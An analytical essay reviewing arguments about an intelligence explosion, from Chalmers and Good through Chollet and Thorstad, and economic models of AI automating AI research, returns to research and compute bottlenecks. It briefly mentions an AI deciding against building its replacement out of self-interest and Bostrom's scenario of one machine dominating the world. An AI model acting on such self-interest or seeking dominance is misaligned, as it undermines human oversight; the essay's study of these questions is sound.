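Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to imitate its workings closely enough to reproduce intelligent behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to do it faster. He later relied less on the evolutionary argument because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, and only creatures on planets where it had that luck would exist to consider the question.

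The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve. Sexual reproduction makes human-level minds but isn't extendible, since getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent. Programming and machine learning are extendible, because engineers routinely improve on the first version. An opponent of this premise would have to hold that human intelligence is close to a maximum, or that our ability to build minds happens to stop at our own level.

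The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Suppose that the first AI+ exceeds its maker's intelligence by δ, and that every machine can build a successor that is more intelligent by at least δ. A long enough chain of successors then reaches any level of intelligence. If δ is a 10 per cent improvement, 49 generations multiply intelligence by more than 100.

To justify the chain, Chalmers needs his proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's word "unquestionably" rests on the same assumption. The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine over the 49 generations.

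Chalmers also restated the argument without the word "intelligence", for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. Let G be some ability, such as programming, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. If people can build something with more G than they have, and G′ then keeps rising at least in proportion to G, G explodes. This matters only if a second ability, H, such as doing science, rises with G. Chalmers thought this more plausible for science than for happiness.

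### What could stop it

On this analysis, a singularity can fail to happen in three ways. There may be no ability that amplifies itself, improving such an ability may not improve others, or a defeater may stop the process. Chalmers thought defeaters the most serious obstacle. They can be circumstances, such as a war or an energy shortage, or choices, such as a government banning the research or an AI+ deciding that building its replacement is against its interests. He thought the choices more likely to matter, although cadets and staff he met at the West Point military academy doubted that the American government would stop the research, because it would fear another country getting there first.

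The exception for defeaters could make the argument trivial, since anyone can predict an event "unless something prevents it". Chalmers therefore restricted defeaters to things that stop a system from using an ability it has. He admitted that the line is blurry. If a machine can design a better chip but nobody has a factory that can make the chip, one could say either that the machine lacks the ability to build its successor or that a defeater stopped it from using that ability.

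The main objections attack different steps, and they would rule out different amounts of growth if they were right.

| Objection | What it attacks | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Minds depend on bodies, culture and surroundings | Premise 3 | A machine that leaves the rest of civilisation behind |
| Science has feedback but advances linearly | Premise 3 | Any acceleration |
| Ideas get harder to find | Premise 3 | Any lasting acceleration, if difficulty rises fast enough |
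| One slow component holds back the rest | Premise 3, or a defeater | Unlimited acceleration only |
| People and companies remain in the loop | The assumption that each machine creates the next | A runaway without people |
| Skill at AI research doesn't carry over to other skills | The link between G and H | An explosion in anything else |

### Evidence for proportionality

Chalmers offered little evidence for the proportionality thesis. His example was Alan Turing, whom he took to be only slightly better at design than an ordinary person. Since Turing's designs led to the computer, while an ordinary person designs nothing much, a small difference in design ability seemed to make a huge difference in the product.

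The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), noting that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. The example also relates Turing's design skill to the intelligence of the machines he designed. A feedback loop requires the machines themselves to have design skill, and Turing's had none. Turing's advantage may not have been small either, given how much he achieved.

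These criticisms succeed, and Chalmers had more or less seen the problem himself. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 commentaries and was mildly disappointed that none had examined the proportionality thesis, on which he thought the whole argument might depend. One commentator, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, did object that ever smaller improvements add up to a limit. Chalmers replied that his definition of δ excludes shrinking improvements. This answers the logical objection but doesn't show that real machines will keep improving by δ.

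A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a parody of Good's argument, in which a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one of the things teachers do, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this to happen, and the obvious explanation is that pupils' brains limit what even a perfect teacher can achieve, whereas engineers can at least change a machine's hardware. But Good's three sentences don't include this difference. Since the parody has the same form as his argument, the form can't be what makes his argument convincing.

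Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools. The thesis conflates the two. Human techne has grown enormously while our brains have stayed nearly the same. If designing AI depends mostly on techne, a more intelligent machine with the same laboratory might be only a slightly better designer.

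As a fallback, Chalmers argued that even if minds can't get much better than the best human ones, they can get faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thought it would be roughly as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a limit on the quality of thought would make machines harmless. But the Manhattan Project spent much of its time and money on enriching uranium and producing plutonium, and faster thinking would not have finished that work in a second.

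### Chollet and the surroundings of a mind

François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, emphasized this dependence on the outside world more strongly in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, a culture and an environment. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and children who grow up without human company never acquire language. On this view, improving the brain alone would not make the system more intelligent, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt would not by itself produce more goods.

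Yudkowsky replied within weeks in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He had founded MIRI as the Singularity Institute, to bring the singularity about sooner. He generally asked whether each argument would also have shown that humans can't be much cleverer than chimpanzees. For example, chimpanzees also depend on their environment, but that doesn't prevent humans from being much cleverer.

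Chollet had appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence is always specialised. Yudkowsky answered with an eighteenth-century rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two-thirds. This rule is more general than one that always gives 73 per cent, because it works for coins with any bias. It has no advantage in worlds where past tosses are no guide to future ones, and the theorem gives such worlds equal weight. Our world isn't one of them, so some methods are more general than others here.

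The replies about bodies and culture are also fairly strong. Chalmers had already pointed out in 2012 that builders can give an AI a robot body and other minds to talk to. Yudkowsky added that an AI could need some experience without needing decades of it. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

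Go is a convenient example for Yudkowsky because the program could play millions of games inside a computer and use the rules to determine who had won. A machine studying biology has to wait for cells to grow. So Chollet is right that surroundings matter, but his argument supports a limit on how fast minds can learn from the world, not the conclusion that a better mind brings no advantage.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) agree with Chollet that intelligence is social, and claim that some of the best reasoning models improve by simulating a debate among several viewpoints. Unlike him, they expect an explosion, in the form of a growing society of people and machines that resembles a city more than a single enormous brain. If they are right, the social nature of intelligence affects who takes part in a runaway but does not prevent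 one.

### Does science advance in a straight line?

Chollet's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that science already improves itself, since discoveries provide better tools for making discoveries, yet its progress is roughly linear. Physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before. He concluded that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks and cancel the effect.

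Yudkowsky thought that world economic output refutes the general claim that bottlenecks limit feedback to linear growth, because output has grown exponentially despite them. The example does refute that claim, but it doesn't support an explosion, since the economy has recently grown by only a few per cent a year.

In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky largely conceded the point about science itself. He agreed that recent progress looked roughly linear, and blamed the same human inefficiencies as in his 2013 paper. But he denied that brains had never been a bottleneck in AI research. He guessed that speeding up the researchers a thousandfold, but not their computers, might make progress 50 times faster, and he expected at most a fivefold gain from speeding up only the computers by the same factor.

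Whether scientific progress looks linear depends on what one counts. In the AI Podcast clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet rejects the number of papers, which has grown quickly, because it measures the resources that science consumes. He looks instead at how densely important discoveries are spread over time. But if keeping discoveries coming at the same rate takes ever more scientists, the feedback still exists and something offsets it. That is most likely the growing difficulty of the problems, which is where Thorstad's main objection begins.

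### Fishing in a deeper pond

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. He cites evidence from medicine, farming and computer chips that each advance now takes far more research than it used to. He expects artificial researchers to meet the same rising difficulty because they would face the same problems. A small loss of productivity in each cycle also adds up to a large one over many cycles.

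The best reply is that even if discoveries keep getting harder, a runaway can still happen if research speeds up faster than the difficulty grows. Suppose that the first doubling of AI ability takes a year, that each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and that every doubling of ability also doubles the speed of research. The second doubling then takes nine months, the third takes under seven, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After 20 doublings, the next one needs about 3,300 times as much research as the first, but research is about a million times faster. If each doubling needed three times as much research as the one before, the second would take 18 months and progress would slow down from the start.

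So rising difficulty prevents acceleration only if it outpaces the machines' capacity for research, and economists have tried to measure which grows faster. Thorstad is right to insist that someone measure this. If a defender's argument needs the favourable ratio to last through 20 doublings, one example from the 1930s is not enough to support it.

Thorstad also examines the argument in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines the rate at which intelligence rises as the effort put into improving AI divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. He supposes that a roughly constant human effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance must fall in inverse proportion to the capacity already reached. Once the machine provides the effort, intelligence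 I grows at a rate proportional to I × I, which is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2.

Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because the research needed to sustain Moore's law grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. This is true, but it weakens the argument less than he suggests. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity grew about three millionfold over the same period. Allowing for the extra effort reduces the exponent from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives a singularity, provided the machines' contribution to research rises in proportion to their hardware capacity.

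Thorstad denies this. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting. The number of transistors on the best chips rose by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and anyone who did would need to explain what that number means.

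This objection is weaker than it sounds, because how disappointing such gains look depends on the choice of scale, as with chess ratings. Chalmers's G offers a way round it. The loop doesn't need a number for intelligence if we can measure research directly, for example by the cost of getting work worth a year of a good researcher's time. If AI research cut that cost quickly enough, research could accelerate sharply whether or not the machines were "a thousand times more intelligent". But a defender of the runaway then loses the comparison with the mouse. A vast amount of cheap, competent research would transform the world, but it isn't obviously a mind as far beyond our understanding as ours is beyond a mouse's.

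### One slow component

Thorstad argues that a bottleneck limits how much a process can speed up, however much everything else improves. If the steps that take nine-tenths of the time become instantaneous and the rest don't change, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. The unchanged steps might be mining, building a chip factory or generating electricity.

The usual answer is that intelligent agents look for ways around an obstacle. Yudkowsky observed that the world economy did not stop growing in 1200, when it might have run out of wheat. In AI research, an agent short of computing power might find experiments that need less of it. But *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats it as an open question whether more thinking can replace computing power or whether every idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of it.

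If nobody finds a way round a fixed bottleneck, growth can't accelerate for ever, but it could still be fast enough to make a decade very disruptive. People who cite the arithmetic tend to overlook this. A tenfold speed-up would fit a century of progress into ten years. Yudkowsky's guess of a 50-fold speed-up implies that about 2 per cent of the work can't be sped up, so he and Thorstad may disagree more about the size of bottlenecks than about whether they exist.

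### The "self" in self-improvement

All these arguments describe machines improving machines, but in practice companies improve them, using chips from suppliers, data that people wrote and goals that managers chose. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the same point about systems that learn by playing against themselves, since people still define the options they search and the measure of success. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned to play a game that people had invented.

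This is a weak objection to acceleration, because Chalmers's argument doesn't require a machine to improve itself. Each machine helps to create the next, which is a different machine, and the system that improves could be a whole company, including its staff. The people would then be another slow component. If they do a twentieth of the work and can't do it any faster, the company can speed up by a factor of at most 20. This limits the runaway for as long as people remain necessary, and it also means that someone could stop it.

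*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes getting better at tasks from getting better at improving, and argues that improvement compounds only if a system can refer to itself. The distinction is useful and matches Yudkowsky's example of the man who buys one bond and spends the interest. The requirement of self-reference is more doubtful. Chalmers faced a similar claim in 2012 from the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who held that designing a mind above the human level requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial evolution can produce abilities that their designers don't understand.

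The "improvement" in AI self-improvement is harder to establish than the "self". Salvaggio compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The comparison is apt because the resulting howl is greatly amplified but useless. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly argues that training a model on its own output changes the model, but that the change may be useful, neutral or destructive.

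A loop therefore needs a signal that distinguishes better from worse. Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics to training in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Many questions can't be checked this way. In a study from the summer of 2026, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could build the software for the experiments, but Salvaggio reports that they failed badly at the rest. They didn't respond to feedback or abandon approaches that clearly weren't working.

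Defenders of the runaway will say that this evidence covers only the agents of one summer, and given the pace of progress they may be right. They can also say that AI research is easier to check than most science, because a new training method either lowers a model's error or doesn't. But no automatic score exists for choosing which question to ask or deciding what result would settle it. The remaining objection is that the feedback loop should run fastest for abilities that a program can grade, and it's not obvious how much other abilities will improve with them.

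### From AI research to everything else

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) bears on Chalmers's G and H. It argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence across all subjects. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. For example, when a school teaches only to the exam, its pupils score higher than their understanding warrants. AI systems doing AI research could likewise raise every benchmark score without a matching gain in abilities that no benchmark measures.

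Chalmers had anticipated part of this. He conceded that G might not directly bring H, but thought it would probably bring the ability to build systems with H. A superb AI designer that is bad at diplomacy might still be able to build a machine that is good at it. That is plausible if the designer can recognise good diplomacy. If it can't, it has nothing to train the machine on, and Reed's problem applies again. So an explosion in programming would probably spread to mathematics and much of engineering, but I am less confident that it would spread to wisdom.

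### A limited runaway

Several of these objections, most clearly the one from physical limits, do not rule out a finite acceleration. Thorstad notes that transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and Chalmers agreed from the start that physics limits intelligence. But nobody has shown that this limit is close to the human level. Yudkowsky compared the runaway to a supernova, which is finitely hot but still too hot for a fireproof suit to protect anyone.

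Recent defenders mostly argue for a finite speed-up. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) respond to the sceptics by hypothesising a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. Their hypothesis doesn't mention minds that are orders of magnitude beyond ours. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI systems' capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

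Thorstad complains in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety interview recorded in October 2025, that people fall back on weaker versions of the claim when challenged. The complaint is fair if they keep using conclusions that only the strong version supports. For example, Bostrom's argument that one machine could dominate the world relies on a takeoff so fast that no rival can catch up. A tenfold acceleration shared among several companies might not produce such a takeoff.

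Thorstad set out to refute sustained growth over many orders of magnitude, and his arguments are much better against that than against the weaker claim that AI will progress unusually fast for a few years. His demand for extraordinary evidence is also less justified when the claim is less extraordinary. AI researchers remain divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which defines one as exponential growth in capabilities. Exponential growth can be fast or slow, though, so two people who expect the same future can still disagree about "the intelligence explosion" unless they say how fast they think AI will improve and for how long.

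## Economic models of AI doing AI research

Economists were modelling how fast research advances, and how long it can keep up its pace, well before anyone applied the models to AI. Most recent work on an intelligence explosion starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ scales how much each researcher discovers. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams may chase the same idea without knowing it, and large groups spend time on coordination, so doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate by 52 per cent. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as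 advanced, the same researchers improve it at half the previous percentage rate.

Earlier growth models had in effect set β to zero, so a fixed number of researchers would improve technology by the same percentage every year, and more researchers would improve it faster. Jones objected that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had grown about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, yet economic growth had not sped up. With β above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slowing growth, and steady growth requires a growing research workforce, which Jones attributed to population growth.

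### AI in the researchers' place

Now suppose that AI systems can do everything human researchers do. The size of the workforce then depends on how much computing power, or compute, a company has (C) and on how efficiently its software turns compute into work. If A stands for that efficiency, then L = CA, and doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives

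dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. The λ term raises p because better software adds researchers, and the β term lowers it because better software makes the next improvement harder to find. The equation has a finite-time singularity exactly when p > 1, which means λ > β. Economists usually use the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. Since β is positive, the condition is equivalent to r > 1.

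Suppose that λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If β is 0.5, then r is 1.2, p is 1.1, and each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last. The doubling times add up to about 15 years, at which point the model reaches a singularity. If β is 0.75, then r is 0.8, p is 0.85, and each doubling takes about 11 per cent longer than the last.

| Time since the start | Doublings if r = 1.2 | Doublings if r = 0.8 |
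|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| 10 years | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| 14 years | 40.0 | 8.9 |
| 15 years | no finite value | 9.3 |

After five years, software in the first case is only about three times as efficient as in the second, so here too the early part of the curve is a poor guide to the rest of it.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord notes that an equation of this type describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, not in intelligence, because it only adds researchers of the same ability. He treats it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors cleverer. A more practical problem is that the number of researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a model, while most measurements of A track the cost of training one.

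### Estimates of the returns to research

The ratio r is easier to measure than λ or β separately. Dividing the Jones equation by A gives the proportional growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). If that rate stays constant while research effort grows, L^λ must be rising as fast as A^β, so A doubles r times for every doubling of L. An economist can therefore estimate r by dividing the number of doublings of output over some period by the number of doublings of effort.

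In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues collected figures for farming, medicine, computer chips and the whole American economy, and found that research productivity was falling in almost every case. For the whole economy, it halved about every 13 years, and the figures imply an r of about a third.

Thorstad cites the growth in research effort on chips as evidence against a runaway. That effort doubled 4.2 times, but the capacity of a chip doubled about 21.5 times over the same period, so r, the number of doublings in capacity per doubling of effort, was about 5. Falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero, and r can still be far above 1.

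Software matters more here, because an AI system can rewrite software without waiting for a factory. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for several kinds of software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) summarises those results and a later estimate by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, which counts only the thinking that goes into research and allows for kinds of progress other than efficiency. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), whose 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also uses values of r, which Dong reports in an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

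| What improved | Doublings of output per doubling of research (r) |
|---|---|
| The whole American economy | about 0.3 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | about 5 |
| Several kinds of software (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho) | 0.8 to 3.5 |
| AI software (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Three subfields of AI (the September 2026 paper) | central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 |

Most of the central estimates for software are slightly above 1, and their ranges include values on both sides of 1. Davidson and his co-authors put the chance that the software loop can sustain an acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) had earlier examined the same question in terms of r. Forethought, the research organisation that published both reports, says in its summary that the feedback "could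 overcome diminishing returns".

Estimates of r are shaky partly because studies disagree on how fast AI software improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published figures. One study finds that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year, and another finds that it falls to a tenth. A separate study finds that efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold in the largest. Staff and chips at the leading companies have both roughly tripled each year. If research effort triples, r is 1 when efficiency also triples, 2.1 when it rises tenfold, and 0.4 when it rises 1.5-fold. The choice of study can therefore determine whether the loop is above or below the threshold.

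Even a precise value of r would not give a date. The exponent p exceeds 1 by λ − β, which equals β(r − 1), so two loops with the same r can accelerate at quite different rates. Li and colleagues report central values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from the September 2026 paper, which make r about 1.39 and p equal to 1.39. The singularity is then a little over four times as far away as the end of the first doubling. With λ = 0.6 and the same r, it would be nine times as far away. (A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling research labour more than doubles the rate of discovery, which Jones's idea of duplicated effort would not allow. It might make sense if the labour also gets better, and not just more plentiful.)

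Starting from a growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, Li and colleagues calculate that this equation reaches its singularity after 16.7 months. They then model improvements as arriving at random times. If each improvement raises efficiency by 1 per cent, chance has little effect, and the singularity arrives after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90 per cent of cases. If each one doubles efficiency, the range widens to between 10 and 32 months. They offer these dates as illustrations, not forecasts, but the width of the second range is a reason to be cautious about using any model to predict a specific year.

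### When experiments need computing power

All these calculations treat research as if it were only thinking. Researchers also train trial models to test ideas, which takes compute. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about a tenth of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of its models, and nearly all the rest for experiments. If the company suddenly had a million AI researchers and the same chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for results. Running the AI researchers would also take chips away from experiments.

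Whether this stalls the loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. An elasticity of zero means the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. A high elasticity means more of one easily makes up for less of the other.

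The table shows how much research increases when thinking increases and compute stays fixed. It uses economists' usual formula for this, which holds σ constant, and starts with equal weights on thinking and compute.

| Amount of thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
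| Without limit | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

If the elasticity σ is below 1, research has a ceiling, and a loop that runs on software alone must eventually stall. The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1, and is 512 at σ = 0.9, so an elasticity slightly below 1 would rule out a singularity but still permit an enormous acceleration.

At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but limited compute still slows research. In standard economics, if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. So 1 per cent more thinking, with no more compute, would raise research effort by only about a third of a per cent. If r is 1 when people and chips increase together, it is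 only about a third when thinking increases alone. This is why Davidson and Houlden adjust their estimate to count thinking only, and why it is risky to apply an r from historical data to a loop with fixed hardware.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from data on staff and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of the two changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. In their baseline model, σ is about 2.6, which means thinking can easily replace compute. Their second model assumes that experiments are useful only if they are close in size to the most advanced models of the day. Those models grew much faster than the price of compute fell, so the price of a useful experiment rose. Here σ is approximately zero, which means more thinking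 without more compute would achieve almost nothing.

The two results use data from the same companies and years, but differ because they rely on different assumptions about how large an experiment has to be. These assumptions cannot be tested with the data. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's group, whose paper describes their findings as inconclusive.

Defenders of the software loop reply that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. That helps if small experiments are good enough, but it helps less if experiments have to match the largest models in size. Even then, with fixed hardware the largest models would stop growing, so the company could run as many full-sized tests as before. Defenders also point out that compute isn't fixed, since the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Both effects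 delay the stall and let progress go further before it happens, but neither shows that σ is above 1.

An experiment could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to its teams and compare the results, or use AI labour in the trial to reduce the cost. The company could spend even less by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

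Compute could also hold back the loop later, when a company trains the finished model. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many past software improvements helped mainly in very large models. Cunningham's group illustrates the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is now the model's ability, A is the quality of the software, and T is the compute used for training. Once A exceeds T, better software brings no further gain until the company gets more chips. Thinking harder about experiments would not remove that limit. A shortage of good training data could have a similar effect.

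### Tasks that resist automation

Compute is one example of a more general problem that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed in 2017. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* treats both production and research as large sets of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and its share of total spending shrinks, as happened with farming when its productivity soared. Growth then depends mostly on the tasks that remain essential and hard to improve.

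Automation can therefore continue forever without growth speeding up. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the automated share approaches 100 per cent, but the growth rate can stay constant because the remaining tasks still limit it. If machines take over every task, including all research tasks, that limit disappears and the outcome again depends on λ and β.

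Thorstad's tenfold limit applies only while the slow steps still take a tenth of the original time. If AI takes over half of the remaining slow work each year, the limit rises to 20-fold after one year and 40-fold after two. How quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks can matter as much as r.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. That is a demanding condition, because the tasks people automate last are usually the hardest to automate. Benjamin Jones (2025) gives a framework for comparing fields by the share of research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Cancer drug research, for example, has a bottleneck with no close equivalent in software research, because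 drugs have to go through trials in patients, who take the same time to recover or relapse whoever designed the drug.

Cunningham and colleagues show how partial automation could produce a spurt of progress that looks like the start of runaway growth. If training a model involves two necessary steps, each using half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them, overall efficiency rises quickly at first. But even if the improved step eventually needs no compute, the other still uses half the original amount, so efficiency can at most double. Some parts of AI software also have a natural maximum. For example, low-level code that runs chips at 50 per cent of their theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. AI is likely to help most with work whose results a program can check quickly, such as making a model cheaper to run. It is likely to help less with the basic design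 of new models, which takes expensive training runs to test.

### How strong the loop is with people still in it

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a version that also applies while people do part of it. They multiply r by two other numbers: the percentage by which a model's ability rises when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent, and the percentage by which research effort rises when ability rises by 1 per cent. If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates even with no additional people or chips. When L = CA, the two extra numbers multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1.

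A tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark tests. If r is 1, the next tripling will come as quickly only if research effort has also tripled. To sustain this pace, each point must therefore raise research effort by roughly 15 per cent, which compounds to nearly a tripling over 7 points.

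The paper compares this threshold with a rough estimate of what AI contributes now. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found that AI helped programmers. Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold.

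The 9 per cent figure is more likely to be too high than too low, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineers' labour is only one input to research. But it is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. If the first 8 points had added 2 per cent each, the last 8 would have had to add about 17 per cent each to reach the same total, which is above the threshold. The calculation suggests that the loop wasn't self-sustaining over the period as a whole, but it can't show whether the loop had become self-sustaining by the end.

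A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9 per cent a point, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56. The loop eventually multiplies growth by 1/(1 − 0.56), so steady growth in people and chips would produce about 2.3 times as much growth in software efficiency as it would without the loop.

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, employs two of the paper's authors. In a July note, it described the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft (METR, 2026). METR lists bottlenecks that could make an acceleration die out, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and concludes that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. The calibration is weakest on how ability affects research effort, for which there are almost no usable data. AI companies could supply some, for example by publishing how they divide research spending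 between people, experiments and running AI agents.

### Software, chip design and chip production

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or, with the help of robots, builds more chips. The table gives their estimates for each. The software loop is the fastest, but if it proves too weak, the others may be strong enough.

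| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it can sustain acceleration alone | Chance in combination with the loops above it | Possible growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | 65% | 75% | A further 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | A further 10⁵-fold, or more with solar power from space |

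The last column is in units of effective compute, which combines the number of calculations with the efficiency of the software. In the past, a thousandfold increase has improved ability by an amount like the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the software loop would have room for about four such jumps. The percentages leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. They are also three people's judgements, informed by data but not calculated from it.

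Feedback loops with longer delays are more likely to accelerate. The loop that could change things within months has roughly even odds of accelerating, while the loop most likely to accelerate takes years to complete. Chip performance per dollar has historically doubled about five times for each doubling of research, although that research included laboratory equipment and not just thinking. In chip production, if robots can build robots and factories, doubling the number of robots doubles what they can build, and any improvement in their design pushes the returns above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower those returns, but innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

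The three authors expect companies to automate the loops in the order the table lists them. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff. Much of the skill in chip design passes from experts to apprentices at firms outside the AI companies, and a chip has to be made before it can be tested. Chip production needs robots that can mine, build and repair, and robotics has lagged behind the rest of AI. Each loop would probably still be running when the next one started, and better chips would make new kinds of software worth trying.

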